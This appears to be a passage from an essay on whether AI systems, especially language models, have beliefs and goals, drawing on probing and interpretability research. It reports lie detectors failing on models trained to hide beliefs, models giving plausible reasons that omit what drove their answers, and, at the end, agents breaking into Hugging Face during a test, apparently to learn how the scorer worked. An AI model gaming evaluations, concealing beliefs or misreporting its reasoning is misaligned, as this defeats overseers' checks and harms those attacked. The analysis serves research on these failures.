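Biehl and Virgo require such beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true, so a machine can reason correctly from a mistaken model of its surroundings. This also permits some odd interpretations, as the following example (which is not theirs) shows.

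An observer can interpret any deterministic machine as updating its beliefs correctly and acting optimally, by imagining a hidden variable that copies the machine's states. For example, a turnstile unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again when someone pushes through. An observer can imagine a lamp in another town that every coin switches on and every push switches off. She can then interpret the unlocked state as certainty that the lamp is on and the locked state as certainty that it is off. She can also suppose that the turnstile gets a reward for letting people through while the lamp is on and for stopping them while it is off. Under this interpretation, the turnstile's beliefs update correctly and its actions are optimal, even though the lamp does not exist.

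The requirement is more useful for testing a particular interpretation. Someone who says the delivery robot believes Bridge Street is closed is ascribing a belief about a real street, which limits which of the robot's states she can identify with that belief. If the robot's camera shows traffic crossing Bridge Street and the state she chose doesn't change, she has good reason to think she chose the wrong one.

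### Goals and mistakes

So far the observer has assumed that the system acts optimally. Real agents make mistakes, which gives her even more freedom in what she ascribes to them. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described an agent by a *reward function*, which scores how good each outcome is for the agent, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner may be rational, biased or incompetent. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

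Let *R* be minus the length of a trip in metres, so that the detour along Station Road scores −650 and a longer one scores −900. A robot that maximises *R* takes Station Road because −650 is higher than −900. A robot that minimises minus *R* also takes Station Road, because 650 is lower than 900. In the first case the robot wants short trips and is good at getting them, while in the second it wants long trips and always chooses the worst option for getting them.

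Brown and Jones sometimes made different predictions when they ascribed different goals to the robot. These two accounts, by contrast, give the same prediction for every junction, including those the robot never reaches, so no experiment on its behaviour could distinguish them.

A preference for simpler explanations doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts, because they differ only by two minus signs and are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that other unwelcome accounts are close to the simplest available. For example, an observer could say that the robot wants to do exactly what it does and succeeds, or that it wants nothing and simply behaves that way. Neither takes much longer to state than a description of the behaviour itself.

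Separating an agent's goals from its mistakes usually takes more than observing its behaviour. Suppose a robot takes a 900-metre detour on foggy mornings. Fog may confuse its camera, or it may prefer the longer road in fog. Its behaviour is the same either way, so an observer needs a further assumption about which goals or mistakes are likely.

Philosophers often make one such assumption when they define agency. Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as rational, and List defines an agent as something that acts towards its goals. Both exclude the robot that wants long trips and always avoids them. This is reasonable, since a state that reliably produced the opposite of what it represented would hardly count as a desire. But neither account explains what the robot does on foggy mornings, because it is mostly successful by both standards. Engineers might find the explanation in its program.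 For example, the route search might read the length of every road correctly and then add a bonus for the longer one whenever it detects fog.

### Restrictions that give an ascription content

Each of these cheap interpretations fails under some further restriction, but no single restriction excludes them all.

| Restriction | An interpretation it excludes | An interpretation it allows |
|---|---|---|
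| It must cover what the system would do in other circumstances | The rock runs the program for a switch | The robot wants long trips and always fails to get them |
| The mapping must be simple | The wall runs WordStar | The robot wants long trips and always fails to get them |
| Beliefs must change consistently over time | The robot still believes that a street is closed after learning that it is open | The turnstile has beliefs about a lamp |
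| The system's internal structure must match | A simple machine that always outputs zero is testing for prime numbers | The housefly runs both a coarse program and a finer one |

The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* illustrates the demand for simplicity with a list of whole numbers. Someone can pair 1, 2, 3 and so on with the successive steps of any program, but the pairing only lists the steps. A run of a million steps needs a million entries, and whoever makes the list has to run the program somewhere else to find out what they are. By contrast, an engineer can interpret the cells of the heating controller with one short rule about their voltages, however long the program runs.

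The length of a mapping depends partly on the vocabulary available for describing the physical states, and too strict a limit on length could exclude a variable that a network really uses. An observer also has to decide how many other circumstances to consider and how closely the parts must match. These choices can affect the verdict on a borderline system, but they don't make every verdict arbitrary. Any reasonable combination of the restrictions excludes the rock, and whether the delivery robot satisfies a given combination depends on facts about the robot.

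## Language models as a test case

The delivery robot's engineers wrote its route search, so they can look up which memory cells record a closed street. The developers of a large language model don't write the corresponding parts. They choose a structure and a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers called *weights*. The developers can inspect every weight and repeat every calculation, but they often can't say what a particular group of weights is for. A critic of agential language can therefore point to a complete low-level description of the model, while anyone who thinks the model has a belief still has to find that belief in the weights and calculations.

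### Predicting the next token

Suppose someone types "The robot took Station Road because Bridge Street was". The program splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, every vector takes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small neural network then transforms the result. The program uses the final vector to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, so "closed" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. It picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

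In the first phase of training, the developers run the model on text written by people and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In a later phase, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", because it strings words together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". A year later Murray Shanahan argued that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, since all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. He accepted that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but thought that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" could only be a figure of speech.

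This objection is more specific than "only an algorithm". Someone who makes it accepts that some mechanisms have beliefs but denies that a language model does, because the model only predicts which words follow others. List's comparison with people doesn't address this objection, since human brains do more than predict words.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that the objection that a language model only predicts the next token, and so has no beliefs, confuses what a system achieves with how it achieves it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make a profit. Similarly, a model that kept track of which streets were closed would be better at predicting the next word of a story about deliveries. In Marr's terms, "it predicts the next token" is a description at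 the computational level, which specifies the task but not the algorithm. The algorithm might or might not involve anything like a belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They don't claim that language models must have beliefs, and they mention evolutionary models in which organisms gain nothing by forming beliefs, or do better with inaccurate ones. List relies on their argument when he defends the possibility of beliefs in AI systems.

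The argument also does not establish what a model would represent. To continue a post by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a model needs to represent the writer's beliefs more than the shape of the Earth. Good prediction may therefore favour representations of what many different people think. Claiming that the model itself believes any of this would require further argument.

Shanahan also held that a believer must be able to update its beliefs in response to evidence from the world. The journal version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, rejects this requirement but argues that models could meet it anyway. Their weights change during training, and after training they can still use new information in a prompt, though only temporarily.

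Some sceptics question whether a model's words have meaning, rather than whether it has beliefs. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. Even if the outputs are meaningless, the model might still have beliefs, just as Bennett's hunting animal may believe that there is a rabbit in the hole without being able to say so. But their claim about intentions directly challenges the idea that models are agents, and it needs separate support from facts about what goes on inside a model.

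### Searching for beliefs with probes

Researchers often look for such facts with a *probe*, a small program that they train to read a larger model's internal state. They give the model a sentence such as "The earth orbits the sun", copy the vector for one of the last tokens from a late layer, and pass only that vector to the probe. If the probe correctly classifies the sentence as true or false, the vector contains information about truth.

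In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on thousands of sentences labelled true or false, covering animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. To check that a probe hadn't just learned about one subject, they tested it on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers and 33 billion weights, and the probes again did well. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

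A second method, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a sentence *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻. The probe gives each a number *p* between 0 and 1, and training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second term pushes the probe towards a definite answer. For example, its penalty is 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. The table gives the results for scientific facts in LLaMA 30b, and the last row also includes sentences about companies.

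| How Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probe | What they tested it on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentences on other subjects | Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Labelled sentences on other subjects | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| Labelled sentences on all subjects, with some negated sentences about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |
| Unlabelled pairs | Sentences and their negations | 50–57% |

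About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18%. The probes actually scored 37–41%, which suggests that they had learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

The unlabelled method failed in a different way. A probe can avoid any penalty by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one, and the trained probe did roughly this. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for the positive sentences and 0.04 for the negated ones, although only about half of each were true.

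Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more training data would solve the problem. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and among those, the true sentences are mostly the ones that are commonly believed and easy to verify online. Requiring probabilities to sum to 1 doesn't exclude these alternatives either, because for any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property equals 1.

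Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his predictions, but he doesn't believe her forecasts and buys shares according to his own beliefs. Similarly, a probe could extract the truth from a model that uses the information in some other way, or not at all.

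More recent probes have had related problems. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were told to lie. Cooney also tested 13 models specially trained to hide a belief. He checked for the belief by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. On these models both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. The fourth detector, which reads the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

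These failures are evidence against the detectors. They don't show that the models lack beliefs, just as Jonas and Kording's failure to find a processor's adders didn't show that it had none.

### Standards for calling a state a belief

A better search needs clearer criteria for success. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

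*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why the model performs well, and false beliefs would rarely do so. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet.

*Coherence* requires the state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. If a model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed this standard on statements containing "not".

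*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, including cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that current models don't meet this standard. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false in a model's vectors could differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella because it is raining. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, its advice should get worse, and it might recommend a newspaper instead. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is hard to test in general, because accurate beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive.

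Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because a scattered representation would be of little use to researchers. They accept that better tools might reveal uniformity where current ones don't. For a realist like List, this is similar to the problem with the delivery robot's scrambled code, because whether a model has beliefs shouldn't depend on how good the available probes are. Uniformity makes more sense as a condition for *knowing* what a model believes about a new subject.

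### Altering a representation

Researchers can directly test whether a network uses information in its internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the output changes as expected. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the position of the pieces from its internal state. When they altered that state to change the probe's reading of one square from black to white, the network's moves fit a board with a white piece there.

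Edits to factual knowledge have had less consistent results. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would usually connect the two in both directions, so by the standard of coherence the edit fell short of producing a belief.

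In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published two clearer cases in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their method breaks a model's internal activity down into *features*, each of which tends to be active for a particular subject. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active while the model produced its answer, although the word "Texas" appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

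In the other experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore affected how the model wrote the whole line.

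These results are better evidence than a successful probe, because they show that the model uses the states. They are also harder to obtain trivially than the unrestricted causal abstractions that Sutter and colleagues studied, because the researchers hadn't designed the features to fit a theory about Dallas or rhymes. But the examples were selected, and Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

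By List and Menzies's test, the Texas feature is a good candidate for a difference-making cause of the answer. It is less clearly a belief, because it corresponds to a concept rather than to a claim that can be true or false, such as "Dallas is in Texas." Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its current activity, from standing beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. The experiment changed the activity but not the weights, which hold the model's standing information about Dallas, and the researchers didn't locate all of that information.

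The rhyme raises the same difficulty as the delivery robot's stored destination. One can say that the model intended to end the line with "rabbit", or that a stored representation of "rabbit" made certain words more probable. Both descriptions predict what happens when researchers suppress that representation. The experiment supports the claim that something in the model plays part of the role of an intention, but it doesn't show that explaining the result requires the word "intention".

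### A log of thoughts

Chalmers argues that researchers should look for *propositional attitudes* as well as concepts. These are states such as believing, wanting and supposing, each of which is an attitude towards something that could be true. If the features for a group of people and for refused loans are both active, the system may believe that banks often refuse loans to members of the group, or it may have the goal of refusing them loans. Predicting what the system will do depends heavily on knowing which attitude it has.

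*Thought logging* is a proposed long-term project to record a system's attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain move will win with a probability of 0.8, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes one thing also believes, in a sense, endlessly many others that follow from it. The log would therefore cover only active or important attitudes.

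Chalmers compares this with a problem that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis asked how we could use all the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but developers have nearly all the computational facts about a language model, so for models the problem is practical. Developers lack a theory of which computational facts make something a belief about Texas. Chalmers thinks most existing theories rely on the information a state carries, what the system uses it for, or both. Probes test for information, and the experiments on Othello and rhymes also test for use.

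Current methods are far from producing a log. A probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. Methods that find features automatically are more open-ended, and one found 34 million in a single Claude model, but these methods mostly find concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024. They trained probes to recognise names and countries in a model's internal state, and another to detect which belonged together, so they could read off a whole statement, such as that Greg lives in Italy. None of these methods reliably identifies goals.

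Chalmers gives three reasons for wanting an agential explanation of a language model even if the algorithm already explains everything the model does. People may not be able to understand an explanation in terms of weights (practical necessity), it may not show *why* the system acted (necessity for a question), and it may miss generalisations (necessity for a generalisation). He accepts that an algorithmic explanation may be possible in principle and will often predict better. None of his reasons makes an agential description necessary in principle, and he doesn't claim that it is.

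He also avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have minds, by allowing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. Researchers can therefore work without settling the dispute, but finding such a goal in a language model wouldn't show that the model is an agent by List's test, which the thermostat fails.

Other researchers have tried to measure goals from behaviour. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues studied how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it is given. They tested each model on small parts of a task, such as measuring simulated blocks, to estimate how well it could do the whole task if it tried. They then compared this estimate with its actual performance. Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate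 difference.

Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' score, this measure doesn't count a lack of ability as a lack of effort. But it starts from a goal in the prompt, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to test. It also doesn't compare the agential description with a non-agential one. A model might do worse on the whole task because it cares too little about the goal, or because long prompts make its predictions less reliable.

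### The network, the character and the whole system

So far, "the model believes" has meant that the network believes. But a network can write a dialogue in which a driver insists that Bridge Street is open and a dispatcher insists that it is closed. If the network believed everything it wrote, it would constantly contradict itself. It seems more natural to ascribe one belief to the driver, the other to the dispatcher, and neither to the network.

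In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested treating chatbots as networks that play the part of a helpful assistant. They used the game of twenty questions to show how such a character differs from a person. A person thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. When a chatbot plays, the user can give up, ask what the object was, and then regenerate that answer. The chatbot may then name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. In that case the system had not selected one object, although the character spoke as if it had one in mind.

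Role play is also a problem for probes. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), many lie detectors fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. The character is sincere when it states those beliefs, so a detector that reports a lie may be correct that the network has information contradicting the statement, even though the character isn't lying. Researchers have to decide whether they are looking for the network's beliefs or the character's before they can say whether the detector worked.

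A third candidate is the network together with its memory and tools. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss *language agents* that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The agents live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each has a file in ordinary English that contains its background, goals and observations. A program selects important and relevant entries from the file and sends them to a language model, which plans the agent's day. The program then adds the plan and new observations to the file.

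One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent's beliefs and desires are best identified with sentences in its file, because of how the program and the network use those sentences. According to most of the philosophical theories they consider, the agent really has these beliefs and desires. They also point out that little besides them unites the agent's many conversations, and Bennett's unity condition requires this kind of pattern.

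Suppose a language model system is planning a party, and its goal is written in a file. If a programmer replaced the network with a different one of similar ability and kept the file, the new system would probably go on planning the party. It would not if she kept the network but deleted the file. The goal therefore belongs to the whole system, much as List suggests free will would, rather than to the file alone.

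Searle would say that the sentence "You desire to hold a party" means something only to the people who read it. A programmer could likewise describe the agent as a loop that sends lines of text to a network. Her description is correct, but to predict whom the agent will invite, she has to run the program or read the lines and work out what someone with that goal would do. To explain the agent's behaviour in a way she can follow, she relies on the goal more than the delivery robot's engineers do, because their program specifies a procedure for finding a route and hers has none for organising a party.

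Shanahan's doubts in 2022 were about the bare network, so he could accept much of this. List's claim is also about whole systems, and he doesn't say that any current system is certain to qualify. Shanahan and List disagree less about the network than their conclusions suggest. They differ from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mainly over how much a system needs besides the right behaviour and organisation. Shanahan asks for more contact with the world than Smallville provides.

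### Explanations that people can follow

List's view that the demand for explainable AI favours agential descriptions draws on another of Miller's claims. Miller says people will expect explanations of AI systems to use the concepts they already use to explain one another, such as belief, desire and intention.

List also mentions a distinction between *explainability*, which gives users an understandable justification for a decision, and *interpretability*, which tells researchers how the system works. An explanation can give users such a justification without showing how the system reached its decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern in the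 examples.

The arguments were fluent and took the form that Miller describes, but they omitted the factor that had made the difference. Herrmann and Levinstein worry about the same problem in hiring. A system that interviews applicants could justify its recommendations by citing their experience while relying on their race or gender, and an applicant who read the justification could not tell.

Miller's findings are therefore a reason to explain systems in terms of beliefs and goals when such explanations are true, but they are not evidence that a particular explanation is true, since people would find a false one just as easy to follow. List's suggestion that designers should build systems with stable belief-like states is more promising, because explanations could then refer to states that engineers can check. Training a model to give better-sounding reasons would not provide such states.

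### A motive for the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in August 2026. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

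This explanation is contrastive in Miller's sense, and it can be tested. Agents that wanted the answers should look for them and use them once they had access, whereas agents that wanted to understand the scorer should study how it awards marks and lose interest if given its rules. Both the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote while acting can count as evidence. The written reasoning is useful because an agent may mention an aim there before acting on it, but Turpin's experiment showed that a model's stated reasons can leave out the real ones. The evidence is stronger when an agent's reasoning and its later choices independently point to the same aim.

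Mint's description of the agents as "running tool calls in a loop" is true, but it would be true whatever their motive, so it can't explain why they pursued one kind of information rather than another. A better non-agential account would start from training. If training had rewarded whatever raised a model's score, it might have strengthened a tendency to seek out information about scorers. This could explain where the behaviour came from, and may be the more useful explanation for a developer who wants to prevent it.

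To predict what the agents would do in a new test, however, the training account has to include which information they would seek and what would make them stop. It then includes a state that guides varied behaviour towards a particular result, which is close to what List means by a desire. Calling that state a learned tendency instead wouldn't affect METR's conclusion. The conclusion would be wrong if the agents had kept behaving the same way after learning exactly how the scorer worked.
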